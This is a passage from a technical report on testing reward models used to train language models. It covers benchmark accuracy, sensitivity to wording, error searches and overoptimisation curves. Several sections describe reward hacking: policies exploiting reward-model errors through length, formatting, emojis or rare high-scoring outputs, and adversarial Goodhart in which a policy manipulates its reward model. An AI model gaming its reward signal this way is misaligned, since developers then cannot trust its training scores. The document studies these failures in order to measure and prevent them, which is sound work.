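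The reward model with the highest accuracy on pairs, out of 24, preferred the suitable response 69.97% of the time. It ranked that response above all three others only 49.16% of the time, and no model exceeded 49.27%. Guessing among the four responses would give 25%. If errors were independent, 70% accuracy on pairs would give about 34% against three other responses ($0.7^3$), so the errors must cluster on certain items. Accuracy on pairs doesn't determine best-of-n accuracy, so a claim about best-of-n needs a test with n responses.

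Zhou and Li also measured consistency, meaning how often all three wordings of a prompt produced the same ranking of the four responses. Qwen3-235B, a large language model that ranked all four responses at once, nearly matched the best reward model on pairs, with 69.77%, but was consistent only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the reward model. High consistency alone does not show that a scorer is good, since one that ignored the prompt would be 100% consistent. Such a scorer would get exactly 50% on pairs and 25% against three rivals, because each of the four responses is the suitable one in turn. One implicit reward model in the study was close to this pattern, with 55% on pairs, 31% against three rivals and 59% consistency.

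Language models wrote nearly everything in this English-only benchmark and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random 20% of the items. People can also reasonably disagree about whether a response is the only suitable one, so part of the shortfall may come from debatable labels.

RM-Bench counts a preference for formatting as an error, while RMGAP can require such a preference. Training a reward model to ignore style altogether could therefore raise its RM-Bench score and lower its RMGAP score. The supplier would need both kinds of test, because customers should get a short answer when they ask for one and the right price even when they don't.

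### Why implicit scores depend on wording

Changes in wording cause particular problems for implicit reward models, which derive a score from the policy's own probabilities. Razin and colleagues traced this to the effect of a single training step.

Take a comparison in which people chose "Yes, I agree" over "No, I disagree", and ask how one step on it changes the score of a new response, "Absolutely, that's right". An explicit reward model (one with its own output layer) turns the network's internal representation of a response, a list of numbers $h$, into a score. If training adjusts only the output layer, the new score changes in proportion to

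$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle .$$

This is positive when the new response's representation is closer in direction to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. Language models tend to represent similar meanings in similar ways, so the score of "Absolutely, that's right" should go up.

An implicit reward model's score for a response depends on the probability of each word. When training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, other first words must become less likely overall. "Absolutely" may be one of them, so the score of a response that begins with it can fall even though it means the same thing. In a simplified setting with one-word responses and fixed internal representations, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model never exceeds 50% accuracy on words absent from its training data. An explicit model can exceed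 50% if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

One test used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The training data contained four ways of agreeing, which were always the chosen responses, and four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, far worse than guessing, because training had led them to rank paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement.

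Ordinary training data contains many more ways of saying the same thing, and there the gap is smaller. These are average accuracies for reward models that the team built from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test cases | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind as training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
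| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind as training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row shows why an ordinary held-out test is not enough. Both designs scored 97% on familiar mathematics, but one dropped to chance on mathematics from another source. In the last row, the two designs perform comparably only because both failed.

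A rival explanation is that implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the task of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, where producing an answer is much harder than checking one. The implicit model couldn't produce a single correct route, but it recognised correct routes in 99.3% of test comparisons, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%. Difficulty in producing answers therefore doesn't explain why implicit models do worse.

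Other results are mixed. Zhou and Li compared an explicit and an implicit model from the same family, and the explicit model did better on pairs, by 62.7% to 55.4%. On RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues found that implicit models scored 2 to 5 points higher with four different sets of training data. Their training data came largely from general conversation, while more than half the test is mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues also found that implicit models did better under this kind of shift. The shift may explain why the findings differ, though nobody has tested this directly.

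In the RM-Bench comparison, Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points when they left the reference policy out of the implicit score. A test of an implicit reward model is therefore evidence only if it uses the exact formula that the developers will use.

### Using the reward model to find its own errors

All the changes so far came from a list that someone wrote in advance. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes REFORM, a method that needs no list because it uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search for errors.

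An error is a clearly good response with a low score or a clearly bad response with a high score. To find good responses with low scores, the method starts from a policy trained to write responses that people prefer. At each point in the text, it chooses among the policy's few most likely continuations based on how much they lower the reward model's score, while also taking fluency into account. The policy is meant to keep the response good while the selection lowers its score. To find bad responses with high scores, the method starts from a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours continuations that raise the score.

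A result counts as an error if it reverses a known comparison, for example if a variant of the preferred response scores below the response that people rejected. The method starts from the 5% of training comparisons that the reward model ranks most confidently, since earlier work suggested that these have the most influence on training. It adds the errors, correctly ranked, to the training data and retrains the reward model. In the experiments, this enlarged the training set by about a tenth, while a competing method that recombines existing data made it eight times as large.

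Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained models on four changes that the search had not specifically targeted: padding, capital letters, repetition and misspelling. They measured how far accuracy fell under each change and reported an average improvement of 35–45% across two data sets and two model sizes, though the retrained models did slightly worse with capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one data set and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each data set had 512 test comparisons, so these losses amount to three and nine comparisons, which could easily be due to chance.

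The original figures matter more for assurance. A reward model that gets about a third of ordinary comparisons wrong is not fit for many uses, even if it is steady under misspelling. The labels are also a weak point, because two language models judged whether the variants were still clearly good or bad, and no person checked the variants used for retraining. If the starting policy writes a response that is subtly wrong, the method will treat a deservedly low score as an error and train the reward model to raise it. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest collecting human judgements on the variants, and a developer with a serious claim to support would have to do so.

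The search also has to start again after each repair, because the retrained model has its own errors. A developer who uses one kind of search to find errors to repair should have a separate team use another kind for the final test, for the same reason that AMLAS keeps verification data away from developers.

### What drives the score

A reward model can rank a test set well by relying on cues that happen to match the right ranking, and it will then fail on cases where those cues no longer match. Testing the model on shifted cases and searching for its errors are two direct checks for this problem.

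One asks how much the score depends on the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split the gap between two responses' scores into two parts:

$$\Delta r(x, y_c, y_r) = \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_c, y_r) + \Delta r_{\text{prompt}}(x, y_c, y_r).$$

The prompt-free part is the preference the reward model would have if it didn't know the prompt. The prompt-related part is what the prompt adds. Any increase in the total gap reduces the ordinary training loss, so a model can improve by learning that longer responses usually win, without learning to connect responses to prompts. To counter this, Mao and colleagues prioritise comparisons with a small prompt-free gap during training. They tested the method on training data in which the longer response was better in 80% of pairs, and looked separately at pairs where the shorter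 one was better.

A tester can roughly estimate this split by scoring the same two responses under many other prompts. Suppose the supplier's reward model scores response A 2.0 points higher than response B under the customer's prompt, and 1.8 points higher on average under 20 unrelated prompts. Then only about 0.2 points of the original gap depend on the customer's prompt.

Unrelated questions are an easy test, however, because a model could pass by detecting only the change of topic. *Poolwise* (2026) sets out a finer test that scores each response under random prompts, random prompts of similar length, the most similar prompts in the data set, and related prompts that ask for something else. Rewordings of the original prompt serve as a control because they should barely change the score. If the score drops for a random prompt but not for a related one, the reward model is probably scoring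 whether the response fits the topic, not whether it answers the request.

A large part of a reward score that doesn't depend on the prompt is not always a fault, because gibberish and threats are bad replies to almost any prompt. The decisive test cases are pairs of responses whose correct order reverses when the prompt changes, as in RMGAP.

The other check applies to reward models that give several labelled scores, such as "correctness" or "safety". These look easier to inspect than a single number, provided the labels are accurate. Liu and colleagues tested one such model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, on short and long versions of right and wrong answers. An accurate "correctness" score would separate right from wrong whatever the length. The model's score did this for safety, where a refusal and a harmful answer look very different, but in mathematics and code the scores for right and wrong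 answers overlapped heavily.

ArmoRM is a harder case because the weights on its labelled scores differ from prompt to prompt. *reward-lens* (2026) describes how the model computes 19 scores for a response and uses a second small network to weight each score based on the prompt. A further step corrects for bias. Even a perfectly accurate "safety" score could have almost no influence on the prompts where safety matters, so an auditor has to check the weights as well as the scores.

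An informal audit of the 19 scores illustrates how much results depend on the choice of test pairs. The audit used 800 ordinary human comparisons from a data set in which people chose the more helpful response in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. The verbosity score agreed with people's choices 39% of the time, the helpfulness score 43%, and the score that the audit treated as safety 52%. Even an accurate helpfulness score would often disagree with these choices, because a helpful reply to a dangerous request should lose when people are choosing the less harmful response.

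The audit then used pairs in which human ratings differed clearly on one quality and little on the others. The verbosity score now agreed with the ratings 95% of the time and the helpfulness score 67%. On pairs about refusing dangerous requests and offensive requests, the safety score reached 87% and 95% respectively. The verbosity label is therefore well supported. The helpfulness label is more doubtful, because several scores with other labels did slightly better on the helpfulness pairs, reaching up to 72%. That lead is too small to mean much with about 200 pairs, but the helpfulness score clearly did not stand out as the best measure of helpfulness.

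For the supplier, a proper test of a "safety" score would need pairs of replies about gas boilers that match in length, tone and helpfulness and differ only in whether following them could hurt someone. It would also need pairs in which the dangerous reply is more polite and better written. If the score still ranks the safe reply first, there is some reason to trust the label on that subject.

### When a search finds nothing

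One repeatable error found by a search is enough to refute some claims, such as the one about the supplier's filter for dangerous replies. But a single error doesn't necessarily refute a claim that errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. The share of search attempts that find an error doesn't give the error rate, because it depends as much on the searchers' skill as on the reward model's faults.

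A search that finds no errors is harder to interpret than one that finds some. It shows only that this method, with this budget and these starting points, did not find an error that its judges would recognise. If testers draw cases at random from the intended use, they can use an absence of errors to set an upper limit on the error rate. They cannot do this with a guided search, because nobody can say what population its attempts represent.

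Pathmanathan and Huang's comparison shows that failing to find errors can be misleading. Randomly changing the text and prompting a language model to alter particular qualities both produced many bad responses with high scores, but these methods were poor at finding good responses with low scores. The search guided by the reward model found many of the latter in the same models. A team that used only the first two methods might therefore have reported that the reward model rarely undervalues good responses. Pathmanathan and Huang say that finding every error may be infeasible, and they don't claim that retraining makes a reward model robust in general.

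When a search finds no faults in a reward model, testers can judge how much that result means by measuring how well the search finds planted faults. A separate team trains copies of the reward model with deliberate faults, such as a bonus for replies that mention a particular regulation, and hides them among normal copies. If the searchers find nine of ten planted faults and nothing in the real model, they have decent evidence that the real model has no faults of that sort. Finding nothing in the real model is very weak evidence if they find only two of the ten. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the detection rate may overstate how well the search finds natural faults.

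The report of a search should also state how many responses the searchers tried, whether they could see the scores or the model's internals, who judged the candidates and when they decided to stop. The number of attempts matters most if the developers plan to train a policy against the reward model. In a training run of 5,000 steps with 512 responses per step, the reward model scores over 2.5 million responses, and each step makes high-scoring responses more likely. A search that stopped after 10,000 attempts would have covered far fewer responses than that training run.

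## Measuring what happens when a policy optimises against the reward model

Searching for a reward model's errors does not change the policy, but optimising against the reward model moves the policy's responses towards those that the reward model overrates. Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Over ordinary responses, the errors average zero. But if we draw 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score, its score averages about 3.5 and its true quality only about 1.8, with error making up the difference. Selection alone causes this shift, since the prompts and the reward model stay the same.

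Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, each time starting from the policy that earlier rounds have changed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fixed reward model makes larger errors as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. The paper lists length, Markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit. Developers have to run the optimisation and measure the results to find out how much these errors matter.

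### Running the test

The test has five steps.

1. Choose a gold reward. It can be human ratings, checkable answers or a stronger model, but the optimisation must never use it.
2. Optimise in stages, with the method planned for real use. For best-of-n, raise n from 1 to 4, 16, 64 and so on. For reinforcement learning, save the policy at regular intervals. Go well past the intended stopping point, because a test that ends there can't show how close the trouble is.
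3. At each stage, collect responses to the same set of new prompts and score them with both the reward model and the gold reward.
4. Plot both averages against the KL divergence from the reference policy, or against its square root, which makes the early part of the curve nearly straight.
5. Find where the gold reward stops rising and set the limit before that point. The margin has to cover uncertainty about where the peak is, variation between training runs, and differences between the test prompts and real ones.

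The stages of a best-of-n test can share one set of responses. Draw a large pool of $N$ responses to a prompt, sort them from the lowest reward model score to the highest, and let $g_i$ be the gold reward of the $i$-th. The average gold reward under best-of-n is then

$$R_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_i ,$$

where the fraction is the chance that response $i$ has the highest score in a random set of $n$ from the pool. This also reduces the labelling. With a pool of 8,192 and n = 1,024, the 40 highest-scoring responses carry over 99% of the weight, so people can rate those 40 and ignore the rest.

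### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues devised this kind of test in 2022. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons between responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team kept 10% for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, known as proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

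The proxies' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold reward to zero at the start. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early rate of improvement and $\beta$ how quickly it wears off, with separate values for each method. For both methods, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward models grew, which suggests that larger reward models withstand optimisation better. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

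The best evidence for the best-of-n curve is that its formula predicted new results well. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward is $R(d) = d(1 - 0.2d)$. Its slope is $1 - 0.4d$, so it peaks at $d = 2.5$, where the KL divergence is $2.5^2 = 6.25$ nats. Setting the upper bound on the KL divergence for best-of-n, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, equal to 6.25 gives a matching n of about 1,400.

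| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

A test that stopped at n = 64 would show only improvement, and the reward model's own scores would give no warning either. Beirami and colleagues proved that best-of-n can beat a single response in at most n/(n+1) of comparisons. At n = 64 that limit is already 98.5%, so a win rate judged by the reward model has almost no room to change.

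The developers could in principle forecast the peak from the results at small values of n, because the gains are already shrinking there. But the forecast is sensitive to measurement error. If they fit the curve to the results at n = 16 and n = 64 alone, and the second result is too high by 0.05, the predicted peak moves from 1,400 drafts to about 270,000. More data points would steady the estimate, but a measurement past the peak would be more useful than any of them.

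In this example, a safety margin reduces the gold reward only slightly because the curve is flat near its top. At 4 nats, or about 150 drafts, the gold reward is 1.20, which is 96% of the maximum. Reaching the maximum takes about ten times as many drafts.

Gao and colleagues found that the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning acted like early stopping. It made the gold reward level off sooner but didn't change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. It did raise the proxy's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warned that this result might depend heavily on training settings. Still, a developer can't cite the penalty as protection against overoptimisation in place of a measured stopping point.

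A limit in nats also does not carry over from one method to another. Best-of-n's divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n, but under reinforcement learning without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the peak would be at about 20 nats.

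### Why the gold reward falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues used a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that sorts the ways this happens into four types.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect in the example of 100 responses. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent, normal and centred on zero, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

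$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

With equal variances, the gold reward rises half as much as the score. Because it keeps rising with the score, this effect can't explain a decline in the gold reward.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a pattern that held in the training data no longer holds outside it. For instance, answers may improve with length across the range seen in training, then get worse beyond it. Gao and colleagues expected this effect to account for most of the decline in their experiments.

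In causal Goodhart, the reward model relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but adding words doesn't make an answer informative.

In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their policies, small GPT-3 models, were too weak to do this, and warned that the fitted curves might break down once policies could. Policies are now far more capable. A developer who extrapolates a curve assumes that the policy won't discover a new kind of exploit beyond the last measured point.

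### What later work confirmed and changed

The decline also occurs on questions with checkable answers, so it is not a peculiarity of the original experiment, which compared a reward model with a gold model standing in for people. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a model with 3 billion parameters answered test questions, and a reward model chose among up to 512 answers to each. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Choosing among 512 answers produces a divergence of at most 5.2 nats, so optimising against a reward model can seriously reduce accuracy well within the range that Gao and colleagues explored.

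Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the limit on KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

The reasoning is that comparisons can only be used to identify good responses among those compared, and the best of $M$ random draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as $M$ grows. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln M$, further optimisation increases risk and provides no new information.

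To test the part of the rule that concerns data, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and measured the peak gold reward for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak. $\ln M$ itself explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between the two, but it rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. In the theory, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%.

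The rule implies that doubling the data justifies raising the limit by about 0.7 nats. It doesn't give the limit itself, because the full formula depends on how much the comparisons for one prompt reveal about another, which is unknown. Aouad and colleagues also selected and reweighted existing responses, leaving tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

The rise and fall still occurs with newer reward models that write out their reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using generative reward models to compare pairs of drafts. A 32-billion-parameter gold model then rated the policies on the Elo scale. One policy trained with a reasoning judge climbed to 803 points and then dropped to 501 by step 460.

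Two results from Raychev and colleagues affect how developers should choose a stopping point. Under the reasoning judges, larger policies peaked sooner. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the one with 4 billion parameters peaked at around step 320 and the one with 8 billion at around step 130. Gao and colleagues had found that two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. That finding is in nats rather than training steps, so the two don't strictly conflict, but a stopping step measured on a small policy doesn't show when to stop training a large one. Raychev and colleagues also found that holding a policy too close to the reference policy lowers its peak gold rating. When they weakened the pull towards the reference policy fiftyfold, using judges that gave only a verdict, the peak rose from 357 to 1,122.

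The test would be simpler if the gold reward could change direction only once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, under best-of-n, the average gold reward either moves in one direction as n increases or has a single turning point, which the paper calls the hacking threshold when it is a peak. As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose that quality rises with the score for the lowest-scoring 99% of responses, that nearly all of the top 1% are worthless, and that the top 0.01% are excellent. The average gold reward then rises at first, collapses by n = 1,000 and recovers by n = 100,000. Developers can reasonably expect a single peak when quality and score have a simple relationship, but they should check this against the data.

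Some developers update the reward model during training so that it keeps up with the policy. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh feedback for each round, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold reward. Huang and colleagues use no fresh labels. They give the reward model access to the policy's internal representations and retrain a small part of it at every step, and they report higher win rates in chat and summarisation. However, the training pairs consist of the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, so if it ranks a bad response first, retraining reinforces the mistake. Both approaches need a test of the whole procedure, because a test of the initial reward model covers only the first round.

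A theoretical result also supports stopping early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe by maximising an imperfect proxy, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true goal. With less capability or weaker optimisation, some imperfect proxies still bring gains. The theory establishes that a useful range of capability and optimisation can exist, but finding that range requires measurement.

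### When a small KL divergence is not a safe one

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while the policy makes one rare kind of response much more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can therefore fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger.

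Suppose one response in a billion from the reference policy scores above 1,000 by mistake. A new policy writes such responses 0.5% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 5 points, its true quality doesn't improve, and its KL divergence is

$$0.005 \ln\frac{0.005}{10^{-9}} + 0.995 \ln 0.995 \approx 0.07 \text{ nats}.$$

If the errors had an exponential tail, so that a score above 1,000 had a probability of $e^{-1000}$, the same change would take about 5 nats. With heavy tails, the policy can get the same gain with less and less divergence by making rarer, larger errors more likely. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any target score and any KL limit, some policy reaches the target within the limit, but they did not show that training would find such a policy.

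They also looked for heavy tails in practice. When they scored 16,000 responses from a chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, the scores looked roughly normal. They then searched for high-scoring token sequences and found none worth exploiting, because using the best one 1% of the time would take about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. However, they could not search every sequence.

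Light-tailed errors in the reward model are not enough to make optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. Quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption failed. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses. For middling responses, with quality between −1 and 1, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only about 0.34, because nearly all of them are middling responses with large positive errors.

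*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies this dependence. If quality and error are both normal and quality varies more, the correlation between score and quality among top-scoring responses fades to zero, yet quality keeps rising. This "benign" case is a reason to plot the average gold reward rather than its correlation with the score. In one heavy-tailed example, large errors go with low quality, and optimisation drives quality to its minimum. This happens faster when the tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine the outcome.

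Several replies replace KL divergence with a measure more sensitive to rare, extreme changes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rényi divergence. At order 2, this is the logarithm of the average probability ratio, whereas KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm. For the policy that exploits the one-in-a-billion error, the ratio is 5 million on 0.5% of responses, so the average ratio is about 25,000 and the Rényi divergence is 10 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.07 nats.

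To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power (keeping the sign). Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, it typically rose and levelled off. Because they created the heavy tails deliberately, this doesn't show that ordinary reward models need Rényi penalties, and they agree that open models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But they also discuss an attack that searches token sequences directly and finds nonsense with abnormally large rewards, so a sample of scores that looks light-tailed gives only limited reassurance. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, a close relative of the order-2 Rényi divergence, often prevents reward hacking better than a KL penalty.

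Best-of-n sampling is less exposed to rare, high-scoring errors because it can make any kind of response at most n times more common. With n = 1,000, an error that occurs once in a billion responses would reach a customer at most once in a million replies. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, so a developer who relies on a KL limit should also inspect the highest-scoring responses at every checkpoint. Developers can also remove the heavy tail by clipping very high scores, but this does harm if huge differences in score sometimes reflect real differences in value, as with trading profits.

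### Choosing the gold reward

The test works only if the gold reward is right where the reward model is wrong. The three main options for the gold reward differ in cost and independence.

| Gold reward | Cost | Independence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Low: it can score a million responses | Weakest, especially with shared training data or a shared model family | Faults that both models have |
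| New human ratings | High: hundreds of comparisons per stage | Better, if the raters have more time and information than the original labellers | Errors that people don't notice |
| Checkable answers | Very low once the check exists | Strongest | Everything outside the check |

A gold model is the only practical way to score enough responses for a full set of curves. Aouad and colleagues scored more than a million, 8,192 for each of 128 prompts. But in such experiments the proxies learn from the gold model's labels, so the gap between the curves shows only how badly the proxies copied it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If a real reward model and its gold model both learned from labellers who liked long answers, both curves will rise as the answers get longer.

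Raychev and colleagues' results show how this could happen. Their gold model agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of human-written pairs, but it came from the same Qwen3 family as the judges and the policies. In one setting, 94% of a policy's stories at its peak rating began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition. The policies trained with verdict-only judges had higher peak gold ratings than those trained with reasoning judges in seven of eight settings. When a different Qwen3 model compared outputs from two of those settings, the verdict-only policies won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference.

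Human ratings avoid some of these shared faults, but they are expensive. Reliably distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50% takes about 800 comparisons, so ten stages would need about 8,000. People can also share the reward model's weaknesses. In one case, hurried evaluators approved more programs even though the programs were hardly more correct. Tasks with checkable answers avoid both problems, but they cover only a narrow range of what a policy does.

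The gas and electricity supplier could combine all three. A gold model would score the policy at every stage of training, and the billing system would check each price and date quoted in a reply. Experienced staff would then rate only the reference policy and the few stages around the proposed stopping point. If the staff ratings fall while the gold model's scores are still rising, the supplier should stop where the staff ratings peak and look for a fault that the gold model shares with the reward model.

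## When a test score can stand in for a training run

Measuring how a reward model behaves under optimisation takes a lot of compute. For *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) had to score over 500,000 responses per reward model before they trained any policy. In comparison, the RewardBench 2 benchmark takes about eight minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. If its scores predicted how a reward model behaves under optimisation, developers could skip most training runs.

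To find out whether a test score can stand in for a training run, researchers give several reward models the same test, optimise the same policy against each of them, and compare the test scores with the training results. They usually report the Pearson correlation $r$, which is 1 if the results rise with the scores in a straight line, 0 if there is no linear trend, and −1 if they fall in a straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in results that the scores account for, so at a correlation of 0.87 they account for about 76%.

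A correlation measured on a few reward models is very uncertain. With nine models, a measured value of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The choice of reward models also matters. If some are terrible, almost any test will produce a high correlation, even a test that can't distinguish a good reward model from a very good one.

### RewardBench 2 and the two uses of a reward model

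RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones. The reward model gets a point only if it scores the right one highest, so guessing would give 25%.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong responses | How the researchers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some of them made on request | Two language models had to agree |
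| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as ending every sentence with an emoji | A program tested the rule |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong answer | Majority vote among models, then people |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that the model should refuse | A language model with a rubric, then people |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | People checked the method, not every item |
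| Ties | 102 | Incorrect, where many correct answers exist | People |

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Malik and colleagues checked that no prompt appeared in 20 widely used language model evaluations. Any overlap would have inflated the correlation between the test and the results it is meant to predict.

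A reward model's benchmark score predicted its best-of-n performance well. The team used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak chat model, to generate 16 responses to each question in seven evaluations of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. The team had first tried stronger policies, but too many of the 16 responses were correct for the selection to matter much. The correlation may therefore be lower for a developer whose policy already does well.

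The results were different with reinforcement learning. The team trained the same policy against 17 of the reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm). The policy averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations before training.

| Reward models | Runs | Benchmark score | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin and prompts as the policy's training | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
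| The same, but poor scorers | 3 | 41.4, 22.1, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Trained on a different set of prompts | 2 | 67.1, 65.8 | 57.0, 58.5 |
| Built from a different chat model | 3 | 72.6, 72.1, 69.5 | 54.5, 55.8, 56.4 |

In the first row, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made no visible difference. Across that row's nine runs, the correlation is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across all 17 runs it is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the reward model that scored 6.1.

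The last row is more worrying for anyone choosing a reward model from a leaderboard. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best of the 17 at picking from 16 responses, yet training against it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The three reward models in that row came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model and the Tulu policy have the same base model but different later training, so a shared family name is not enough to establish a shared origin. The gap remained when the team weakened the KL penalty, and four other benchmark scores showed the same pattern.

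Nobody has established why origin matters so much. In a separate test with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they were built on, but they did not show that this causes the poor training results. They advise taking a model from the policy's own lineage and training it with the data and method used for a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading the high scorer itself.

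The similar results in the first row also need careful interpretation, because for each run the team reported the best checkpoint across a variety of settings. The nine reward models therefore led to similar peaks, but these figures don't show how soon each policy passed its peak or how far its performance then fell. A developer needs that information to set a limit on KL divergence.

### How the design of a test changes what it predicts

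Kim and colleagues asked which kinds of accuracy test best reflect a reward model's behaviour under optimisation. They used 14 public reward models and 500 mathematics problems, with correctness as the gold reward. For each problem, a policy generated 1,024 answers and each reward model selected from them.

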